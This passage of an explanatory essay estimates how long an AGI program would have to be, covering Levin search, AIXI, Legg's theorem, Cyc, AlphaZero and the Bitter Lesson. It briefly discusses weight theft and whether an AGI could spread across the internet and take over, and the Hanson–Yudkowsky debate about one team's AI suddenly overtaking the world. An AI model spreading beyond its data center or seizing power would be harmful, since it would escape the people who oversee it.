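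Alternatively, the thief could take the weights. K3's 1.56 TB would fit on a 2 TB thumb drive, and the thief would not need the curriculum because the model would already be trained. Running it would still take a lot of hardware, since the weights alone would fill the memory of twenty 80 GB GPUs. Carmack expected a human-level AGI to need thousands of GPUs at first and to cost perhaps $1,000 an hour. He thought better hardware and design could bring the hourly cost down to $1 within a couple of decades. He mentioned the thumb drive partly to make a point about safety. He thought such a system could not suddenly spread across the internet and take over, because it would depend on a particular data center.

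### Chollet's knowledge base

Chollet's estimate of 10,000 lines counts only the code, which would operate on a large knowledge base. Summify reports that he compared the code to the scientific method. The rules for testing an idea are short, but the results scientists have collected with them fill libraries. Someone who knew only the method could eventually rediscover those results, but it would take a very long time.

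Some of the library's contents would have to be there from the start. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that his ARC puzzles rely only on "core knowledge" that young children already have, such as what an object is, how to count and some elementary physics. The rest of the library would come from data and solved problems, and the neural network that guides the search through it would need its own weights.

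The deletion test applies here too. If the 10,000 lines could rebuild the library from data, the library would be like the weights of a language model, and Chollet could fairly leave it out of the count. He hopes his method will need much less data than deep learning does, so rebuilding might even be quick. But if people had to type in the knowledge, as the staff of the Cyc project did for decades, deleting the library would destroy work that the code could not redo, so the library should count as part of the program.

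Programmers might supply core knowledge by writing a few hundred lines that define objects and numbers, which would fit easily within Chollet's limit, or the system might learn these ideas from video. His estimate could be too low if the starting set has to include many more ideas than the puzzles require, such as what other people want or why a promise matters, and the code can't learn them unaided.

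## What does theory say about the shortest general learner?

With unlimited computing time, a very general problem solver needs only a few lines of code, which is why Schmidhuber could say that the optimal methods are that short. But these programs would take longer than the age of the universe to solve fairly simple problems, and programs that finish in any fixed time have other limits.

### Levin search

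In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answers are easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Levin's method tries every possible program, gives short programs more time than long ones, and checks whatever they output. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, states it in three lines of English. In Python it looks like this:

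```python
def levin_search(is_correct):
    phase = 1
    while True:
        for length in range(1, phase + 1):
            steps = 2 ** (phase - length)
            for program in all_programs(length):
                answer = run(program, steps)   # None if unfinished
                if answer is not None and is_correct(answer):
                    return answer
        phase += 1
```

Here `all_programs` lists the valid programs of a given length in bits, and `run` runs a program for a limited number of steps, since some programs never finish. In phase 1, one-bit programs get one step each. In phase 2, they get two steps, and two-bit programs get one. Each later phase doubles the steps for the programs already included and adds programs one bit longer.

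Suppose that some program $p$, with a length of $\ell(p)$ bits, would find and check the answer in $t_p$ steps. Phase $k$ gives it $2^{k-\ell(p)}$ steps, so it succeeds once $2^k$ reaches $2^{\ell(p)} t_p$. Theorists choose the programming language so that no program is the beginning of another, and then all the programs together use at most $2^k$ steps in phase $k$. The total time is therefore at most about

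$$T \approx 2^{\ell(p)} \cdot t_p$$

The version above can take up to four times as long because it restarts every program in each phase. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the bound without the factor of four for a version that runs all the programs side by side.

The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ depends on the length of the solution program but not on the size of the problem. If a short, fast factoring program exists, Levin search will be slower than that program by the same factor on ten-digit numbers as on ten-thousand-digit numbers. Theorists often ignore constant factors, and in that sense Levin search is as fast as the best possible program, even if nobody knows that program.

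In practice, the constant is what matters. For a solution program of 100 bits that runs for a million steps,

$$2^{100} \times 10^6 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36} \text{ steps}$$

A computer that ran 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. At 40 bytes a line, 100 bits is only about a third of a line of code. Even if a line holds 5 bytes of information, 10,000 lines hold 400,000 bits, and the factor is about 10 to the power of 120,000.

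Faster computers barely help Levin search find longer programs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. Even if Levin search benefited from all of that growth, each year's tenfold increase would let it reach solutions only 3.3 bits longer in the same time, which is less than half a character of code.

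Experience helps more, because a solver can reuse parts of earlier solutions. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) extends Levin search in this way. In its experiment, the solver first learned to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It solved every version up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. But the two tasks have a similar recursive structure, and Schmidhuber had supplied a programming language with instructions for recursion and for moving the disks.

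### Trading a factor for a constant

Hutter's method avoids the enormous multiplying factor and also works on problems whose answers are hard to check. It spends 10 percent of its time listing mathematical proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another 10 percent calculating those limits for the case at hand, and the remaining 80 percent running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Apart from the time needed to calculate the limit, the method takes at most five times the limit of any such program, plus a constant that roughly doubles with each additional bit in the length of the proof.

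On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber illustrated this with the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If some unknown method solved it in $n^5$ steps for $n$ cities, Hutter's program would also need only a small multiple of $n^5$ steps, plus the constant. If the proof that the method works took 1,000 bits, the constant would be more than 10³⁰⁰. The number of cities would have to reach 10⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, before $n^5$ was as large as the constant.

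Schmidhuber conceded that this overhead makes such methods impractical. The problems people want to solve are "small" in his sense, since almost all possible problems are larger than any given constant.

Hutter also proved that the fastest program for a task is among the shortest programs that provably perform it, if fixed delays don't count. A longer program can save only a fixed number of steps, however large the problem gets, but that number could be 10³⁰⁰. In the earlier example, a programmer who already knew the 100-bit solution could add it to the code, which would take a third of a line and save 40 billion years of searching. In practice, several thousand well-chosen lines could be vastly better than ten, which may be why Carmack's estimate is so much longer than Schmidhuber's.

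The Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's attempt to let a program remove such delays by itself. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its programmers give it axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its goal and what they know about its surroundings. When the proof searcher finds a proof that a particular change to the machine's code would serve the goal better than continuing to search, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

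In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) puts the constant slowdowns of Levin's and Hutter's methods at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A solution program of about 3,300 bits, or ten lines of code, is enough to make Levin's slowdown that large. The Gödel machine could in principle eliminate such a slowdown, but only after finding a proof that a faster version is better. Nothing guarantees that it will find one within a useful time, and some real improvements may be unprovable.

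In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber guessed that the next radical change in computing would come by 2015, although he called the date naive and speculative. He was confident that the change would involve universal learners and search methods like these. AI did change radically in the 2010s, but mainly through neural networks trained by backpropagation.

### AIXI

Levin's and Hutter's methods need somebody to state the problem. A robot or a game player has to discover how its surroundings work, and what earns a reward, by acting and seeing what happens. Hutter's answer, from 2000, is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action on one line:

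$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_{t+m}) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. It looks $m$ steps ahead. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $q$ is a program of $\ell(q)$ bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

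- The last sum covers every program $q$ that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly what the agent has observed so far, followed by one imagined future. Each such program is a theory of how the world works.
- The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ favors short theories. A theory that is ten bits longer counts 1,024 times less.
- The square brackets contain the total reward in that imagined future.
- The alternating sums and maximums average over what the world might do and assume that the agent will respond with its best action each time. The symbol $\arg\max$ picks the action that starts the best plan.

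For example, if the agent has received a reward of 1 a hundred times in a row, the theory "always 1" has a shorter program than "a hundred 1s, then 0s forever", so AIXI predicts another 1. Ray Solomonoff developed this method of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s, and AIXI adds planning to it.

No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. The last sum depends on what every program outputs, but some programs run forever without producing the next symbol, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that fit, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's action.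 If two actions are equally good, for instance, the guesses could switch between them forever. An algorithm can settle on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

The short formula also leaves out the choice of $U$, which is in effect a choice of programming language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an unlucky choice, the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent begins almost certain that it will lose all future reward if it leaves some arbitrary routine. It may then never try anything else, even if the belief is false. The constant by which description lengths can differ between two languages seems harmless in theorems, but it can determine whether this agent learns anything useful.

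*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent related to AIXI in 16 lines of pseudocode. The agent predicts the future reward for each available action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally picks one at random. The pseudocode is as short as Schmidhuber said such programs would be, but one line calls a general-purpose predictor, which accounts for nearly all the difficulty.

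### An AIXI that runs

Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. AIXI considers every program and every future, which no computer can do. Their version predicts the next bit from up to 96 of the most recent bits, averaging over many ways of choosing which of those bits matter and favoring the simpler ones. It simulates 250 to 25,000 futures per decision in the tasks below, concentrating on the most promising.

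They gave the same agent eight small tasks without telling it the rules. The table shows how much experience and computing it needed to perform at or near the best possible level, and the average reward it earned per step.

| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per step | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rewarding cell in a four-cell corridor, without seeing | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
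| Find cheese in a maze, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| The same, but sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Find the rewarding corner of a 4 × 4 grid, without seeing | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
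| Rock-paper-scissors against a slightly predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Poker with three cards, against a theoretically ideal opponent | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The best possible average at this form of poker is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the agent had mastered it. In tic-tac-toe a win earned 2 points, so 0.60 per move is equivalent to a win every 3.3 moves, and a win takes at least three. A simpler planner, which didn't build a tree of possible plans, did about as well on most tasks but averaged −0.97 on the harder tiger task.

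The same agent also learned a version of Pac-Man in which it could see very little of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, seek food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Such generality is impressive for one program, but the agent needed five million steps to master a three-card game. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound, because the patterns in them are too complex for its method of prediction.

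### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether anyone could do much better while keeping the program short. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Legg allowed unlimited time, memory and data, and required only that the predictor always finish each prediction. He proved that if a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence with a description length of up to $n$ bits, then

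$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. A predictor with a wide reach must therefore be a long program.

The proof relies on a sequence that contradicts the predictor at every step:

```python
def contrary_sequence(predictor):
    history = []
    while True:
        bit = 1 - predictor(history)   # the opposite of the prediction
        history.append(bit)
        yield bit
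```

The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence. But a program for the sequence needs only the predictor's code plus these few lines, so the sequence's description length is at most $K(p) + c$. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a description length of up to $n$ bits, this sequence's description length must be greater than $n$, and so $K(p) + c > n$. Predicting at random doesn't help, because the program can calculate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely bit each time.

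Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough, so the limit is nearly exact. He pointed out that the limit also applies to agents that seek rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. So for any AGI of 30,000 lines, there is a pattern it will never learn to predict, however much data it sees, even though a program only a few lines longer can generate that pattern. AIXI escapes the limit only because it can't be computed, so no program can work out its predictions and contradict them.

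Yet Legg also found a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, which includes practically any sequence that a real computer could produce. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and follows one that matches the data. The contrary sequence for this predictor exists too, but computing it takes even longer. The catch is the predictor's own running time. To predict the 51st bit, it needs up to

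$$2^{51} \times 2^{51} = 2^{102} \approx 5 \times 10^{30} \text{ steps}$$

At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that single bit would take about 160,000 years.

These results are consistent with Schmidhuber's claim. A short program can be extremely general if its running time is unlimited. A predictor that has to be fast cannot learn every sequence that is quick to compute, because its contrary sequence is nearly as quick to compute as its predictions. A predictor needs more code or more time to learn that sequence as well.

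Legg also concluded that above some complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. A thousand bits is about three lines of code. He inferred that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

### Does a regular world make it easier?

Legg's theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, and people can't do that either. If a person's guesses follow from the workings of their brain, an accurate simulation of that brain could be used to generate a sequence that contradicts every guess. People still count as generally intelligent, so an AGI doesn't need this ability. Such sequences would matter mainly if an opponent could run a copy of the AGI's code, because natural processes like falling rocks and growing plants don't adjust to defeat a predictor.

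*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar argument about the no free lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method can do well on all possible problems. But nearly all possible data is patternless. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. Real data has patterns. English text, for example, contains only about one bit of information per letter. The paper argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks suit that structure well. If so, a short program could learn most of what people care about, even though it would fail on almost all mathematically possible problems.

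Regularity alone does not make learning fast, however. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, studied how much training data can speed up a solver like Levin's on problems with checkable answers. They proved that the largest possible speed-up is

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h : D)$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the number of bits of information that the data $D$ contains about the solution $h$. Each useful bit halves the search. If training data supplied 60 bits of the 100-bit solution, only 40 would be left to search for, and the 40 billion years would shrink to about one second. Chollet hopes for a similar gain when he uses a neural network to guide the search through his library.

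Achille and Soatto also proved that the number of bits gained can't exceed the description length of the process that generates the problems, so a learner could gain little from a very simple world. They point out that language models keep improving as their training data grows, which suggests that human-made data is far from exhausted. A short, fast learner may therefore need a world that is regular enough to avoid contrary sequences but rich enough to supply hundreds of thousands of useful bits. Those bits would be stored in the weights or the knowledge base, so they wouldn't add to the line count.

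If computing power were unlimited, extra lines of code would be of limited use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can beat an idealized form of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. When computing time is limited, extra lines can also reduce the amount of searching, as in the 100-bit example, but no theorem establishes how many lines an AGI would need for this.

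The length of a program that is both general enough and fast enough therefore remains unknown. Ten lines are enough if time doesn't matter. Legg's theorem gives a minimum length only for a stated reach, and nobody knows how to state the reach of a human mind in bits. Neither result shows whether some program of 30,000 lines, or even 3,000, could learn as broadly as a person on hardware that people can build. Hutter ended his paper by asking whether searching for the programs that are fastest on very large problems typically leads to programs that are fast or slow at practical sizes. He wrote that the known examples suggested slow, but that "this might be due to our inability to do better."

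## Why do others expect a general AI to need a large program?

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, describes a mind in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* as made up of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he writes that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

Minsky based his argument on how rarely people fail badly. Most people go through life without putting a fork in an eye or mistaking a window for a door. He thought that every method a mind uses is imperfect, so a mind with only one would be stuck whenever that method failed. People can switch to another method, try another viewpoint, or fall back on brain systems that evolved in fish and reptiles. They also remember how a method failed before.

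A programmer who had to write all these mechanisms would need a very large program. But people acquire much of Minsky's list after birth, including skills and the methods they learn through language and culture. Carmack could accept all of that and still expect a short program for a toddler-like learner. He and Minsky disagree about what a mind starts with. Minsky thinks it already has several instinctive "protominds" organized for different goals.

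### Forty years of Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to build a large program of this kind. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand until the system had enough knowledge to learn by reading. *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes his argument from 1989: "The more you know, the more and faster you can learn." His earlier program, EURISKO, had invented its own rules of thumb and won two tournaments of a space-battle game, but it eventually stopped producing new ideas, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge.

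Lenat (1995) gives examples of facts his staff typed in, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't make two tables. Books rarely mention such facts, because writers assume readers know them.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the reasoning with the question of whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. The system has rules that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that a loved one's accomplishment makes people happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules until they contradict that assumption, and concludes that the person is probably smiling. The conclusion is only probable because each rule has exceptions.

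Lenat and Marcus put Cyc at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million, or just under $7 each. At 2,000 working hours a year, each assertion took

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 60 \text{ minutes}}{30 \text{ million}} = 8 \text{ minutes}$$

If an assertion is about as long as a line of code, Cyc's knowledge takes up 1.2 gigabytes, which is a thousand times as much as a 30,000-line program and more than the human genome. This knowledge counts as part of the program because it fails the deletion test.

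Lenat's staff did look for ways to enter fewer facts into Cyc. It would have taken about a hundred million facts to state separately that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing is different from each of the others, for example that a moose is not a mouse. Instead, the staff entered biologists' classification of species and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other.

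Lenat's team had less success in finding a short method of reasoning. Cyc started with simple if-then rules, but by the late 1980s the team had switched to a logical language meant to be as expressive as English. A general theorem prover could in principle work with anything written in that language, but only extremely slowly. The team therefore added specialized reasoners, such as ones for solving quadratic equations and balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

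This is a practical example of the problem with Levin search. A short, general method gave correct answers too slowly to be useful, and about 1,100 narrow reasoners took over its work. Even at only 100 lines each, they would total 110,000 lines, several times Carmack's estimate. However, they were part of a system that reasoned from hand-written logic, and a system that learns might not need them.

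Cyc never became a general learner. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described it as ready for commercial use. Its customers included the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to answer questions about heart-surgery records. Liu calls the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting did not arrive. Marcus defends the goal in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* and writes that getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done".

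Language models have since acquired much of this knowledge by starting from random weights and learning from ordinary text, an approach Lenat dismissed as wishful thinking. Their success shows that a learner with trillions of words doesn't need to start with hand-entered facts like Cyc's. Lenat could still be right about a learner with much less data, which is the kind Carmack and Chollet hope to build.

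### AlphaZero's head start

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat, argues that successful learning systems start with more than their makers admit. His main example comes from DeepMind, which announced in 2017 that its program AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go "tabula rasa", Latin for a blank slate. AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes any mind, natural or artificial, as a function of four things:

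$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. For a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be tiny. Marcus found that AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied some of all three. They gave it the rules, the layout of the board and convolution, a network design that recognizes a pattern wherever it appears. They also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, but left this out for chess, where it isn't true.

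Most importantly for Marcus, they built in Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead. From each position it explores the move $m$ with the highest value of

$$Q(m) + c\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(m)}$$

$Q(m)$ is the average result of move $m$ so far, and $P(m)$ is the probability that the neural network gives it before any search. $N$ is the total number of times the search has explored moves from this position, $n(m)$ is the number of times it has explored $m$, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have worked well. The second favors promising moves that the search has rarely tried, because it shrinks as $n(m)$ grows. After hundreds of these explorations, the program plays the move it has tried most. People wrote this search procedure, although the network learned its estimates from experience.

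Marcus compared AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had no rules, no tree search and no information beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. He assumed that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra structure. He also predicted that a system for both kinds of game would need more built-in structure than either had.

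DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero tested that prediction. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so its programmers did not have to give the search the rules. Trained separately on each game, it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and outperformed earlier systems on Atari games. MuZero still used tree search, so Marcus was right that its makers had not started from a blank slate, but he was wrong that covering more games would require a longer list.

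None of this structure takes much code. The following function produces all eight versions of a Go board:

```python
def symmetries(board):
    for turns in range(4):
        turned = np.rot90(board, turns)
        yield turned
        yield np.fliplr(turned)
```

A simple implementation of the tree search takes perhaps a hundred lines, as does one of the rules of Go. AlphaZero therefore shows that a few hundred well-chosen lines can make a very large difference, which is compatible with every estimate except perhaps Schmidhuber's.

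General intelligence might need much more. Marcus lists ten things that might have to be built in, including objects, causality, paths and obstacles, and a way to weigh costs against benefits. He later regretted leaving out time. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun told him in a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate. Even if Marcus is right and each item takes a thousand lines, the total would only just exceed Chollet's limit.

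But Cyc gives some reason to doubt that a concept like "object" would stay within a thousand lines. Its staff once entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and Cyc inferred that a melted bronze statue remains a statue, so someone had to add an explanation of statues. A hand-written account of objects could keep growing this way for years, whereas a learned one would add to the system's weights instead of its code.

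### Content or architecture?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one small team could build an AI that suddenly overtook the rest of the world. The size of the program such an AI would need mattered to both of them, because a small team might find a few deep insights before anyone else but could hardly write down everything an intelligent system needs to know.

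Yudkowsky thought that insights about a system's basic design, or architecture, would matter most. He pointed to human evolution, in which a modest redesign of an ape's brain led to science and spacecraft. He admired EURISKO but thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people go almost straight to a good idea instead of searching through countless bad ones. He thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. But a few insights could still require a large program. Some years earlier, Yudkowsky had described intelligence as the product of a complex set of principles, which sounds closer to Minsky's view than to Schmidhuber's.

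Hanson drew the same lesson from EURISKO as Lenat did. He found it plausible that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If so, progress would come from many people accumulating and sharing content, and no single team would leap ahead. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and he thought machines would be able to use it long before they could use ordinary human writing.

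The second prediction was completely wrong, because language models learned from ordinary writing and made little use of Cyc. Yet Hanson was right that content matters, since a short program like microgpt becomes a capable assistant only with far more computing power and trillions of words written by other people. He was wrong to think that somebody would first have to translate those words into logic. Yudkowsky's view of architecture was also fairly accurate, because a few ideas such as attention made it possible to use all that text.

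Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived the case for a few deep insights in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human cortex has a simple, or fairly simple, core of intelligence that language models lack. People did not evolve to do quantum physics or run companies, so he reasons that the cortex must contain a learning algorithm general enough for all such tasks, not a special mechanism for each. He expects researchers to find that algorithm.

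The brain's anatomy offers some support for the idea of a single learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has much the same structure throughout. It contrasts the idea with the view, much like Minsky's, that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms. Byrnes's view allows for many inborn mechanisms, because he assigns most instincts and drives to older parts of the brain such as the brainstem. But uniform anatomy only suggests a single algorithm, since similar tissue could run different algorithms in different places.

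One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody might already have found it. *Foom and Doom 1* concedes that overlooked breakthroughs with huge profit potential are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases as a small example of an idea that people could have had much earlier. Another objection, from the discussion that followed, is that even the right algorithm might do nothing interesting without a good environment and other people to imitate. In that case, Byrnes's view that the code is short could be compatible with Hanson's view of the importance of content.

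### The bitter lesson and a better one

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of four fields has already shown that researchers should build little of their own knowledge into AI. In chess, researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

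Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Built-in knowledge helps at first, when computers are too slow to do without it. Later it gets in the way of methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a later comparison in reinforcement learning, in which general techniques for stabilizing training outperformed improvements specific to that field.

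Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and gives this as the reason not to write them by hand. He and Minsky could agree that an adult mind is complex while disagreeing about whether programmers or a learning algorithm should create that complexity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that these systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network, choose the training method, assemble and label the examples, and now design chips for particular kinds of network. He calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand." He also describes a vision system that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and Brooks thinks that labeling enough images to teach a network about color is another way of building that knowledge in.

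He is right about the labor, but most of it went into data and hardware. The part that stayed in the code can be very short. For example, suppose a layer turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into a grid of 26 by 26 values. If every pixel has its own connection to every value, the layer needs

$$784 \times 676 = 529{,}984 \text{ weights}$$

A convolutional layer that reuses one 3-by-3 pattern across an image needs 9 weights for that pattern. It takes one line of PyTorch, the same as a fully connected layer. Convolution is less flexible, and its advantage depends on a human insight about images, but that insight doesn't make the program longer.

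Brooks predicted that making a network learn this insight for itself would multiply the cost by many orders of magnitude. In 2020, researchers at Google tried something close to this with their Vision Transformer, which cut images into squares and processed them with attention, much as a language model processes words. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, where their built-in knowledge substituted for data. When trained on 300 million, it did better than they did and used less computation than the best of them.

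### What recent systems dropped and added

In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialized systems, one of which included a hand-written geometry engine. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025 a version of the company's general model, Gemini, reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit without the translation or the geometry engine. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English.

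Tree search, which Marcus considered the most important thing built into AlphaGo Zero, did not carry over well to language models either. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried it while developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but abandoned it. They got better results by rewarding the model for correct final answers. The model learned to check its work and go back when an approach failed, so it did some searching without a formula written by a programmer.

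The 2024 version of AlphaFold also dropped some of its built-in geometry, so it no longer guarantees the same answer when a molecule is rotated. DeepMind instead trained it on randomly rotated examples, which moved the knowledge from the network's design into its data. GPT-6 Astra can operate a screen, which may similarly replace the connectors that link assistants to other software.

Developers have also added components. suthakamal (2025), in *Revisiting Minsky's Society of Mind in 2025*, argues that they are putting Minsky's theory into practice with models that contain many specialized networks and with teams of agents that work together. Kimi K3 resembles a society in that it has 896 small networks, but a programmer can define one of them and create the other 895 with a loop. The networks start with different random weights and specialize during training, so the code contains almost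 none of the diversity that Minsky described.

| Addition | Who writes it | Code or data? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among many small networks | Programmers | Code, perhaps tens of lines |
| Agent loops and tools | Programmers and AI models | Code, from about a hundred lines to hundreds of thousands |
| Standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation | People, in ordinary language | Text that does some of the work of code |
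| Practice tasks | People and AI models | Data |
| Programs that check answers to the tasks | People and AI models | Code in form, training data in use |

It is unclear whether a model's standing instructions should count as code. They can specify when the model should search the web or how it should format an answer, which a programmer would once have written as code. Ten thousand words of instructions would take up about 60 kilobytes, or 1,500 lines at 40 bytes each, so counting them would not greatly change Carmack's estimate.

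The checking programs could greatly increase the line count. If a laboratory trained a model on 100,000 tasks and each needed its own 50-line checker, the checkers alone would total five million lines. Carmack could exclude them as part of the curriculum, since the finished model runs without them. But another team would need them, or something equivalent, to train the model again. Brooks's objection is strongest here, because other people and machines write millions of lines to teach a short learning algorithm.

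## Would a short program be easy to find and write?

Carmack concluded from his estimate that one person could write the program for AGI. At 60 words a minute, one person could type 30,000 lines in about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of work, but discovering what to write is much harder.

Suppose that each line holds about 5 bytes of information, or 40 bits, as it would if program text were as predictable as English. The number of plausible programs with $n$ lines is then

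$$N(n) = 2^{40n}$$

Each additional line multiplies the possibilities by about a trillion.

| Lines | Plausible programs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹² |
| 7 | 10⁸⁴, more than the atoms in the observable universe |
| 100 | 10 to the power of 1,204 |
| 30,000 | 10 to the power of 361,000 |

This growth is why Levin search, which tries every program, fails on all but the shortest. People instead start from programs that already work, and most of Carmack's 30,000 lines would be ordinary engineering. There may also be many programs that would succeed. Kushner, in *Masters of Disruption*, quotes Carmack as expecting in 2021 that there would be "a ton of ways to do it". That would make one easier to find, but by this count even a trillion solutions would offset only the difficulty added by one line.

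It matters more whether researchers can test the missing ideas one at a time. For example, AGI might need six new ideas, with a thousand plausible candidates for each. If every correct idea improves the system by itself, 6,000 experiments would find all six. If nothing improves until all six are in place, there are 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, combinations to try. Someone who ran four one-hour experiments at a time would need about two months in the first case and nearly 30 trillion years in the second, even though the finished program would be equally short in both.

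### Four characters in 2015

Real discoveries often fall between these extremes. In December 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections, which almost all large neural networks now use. The change to the code is tiny:

```python
x = layer(x)        # before
x = x + layer(x)    # after
```

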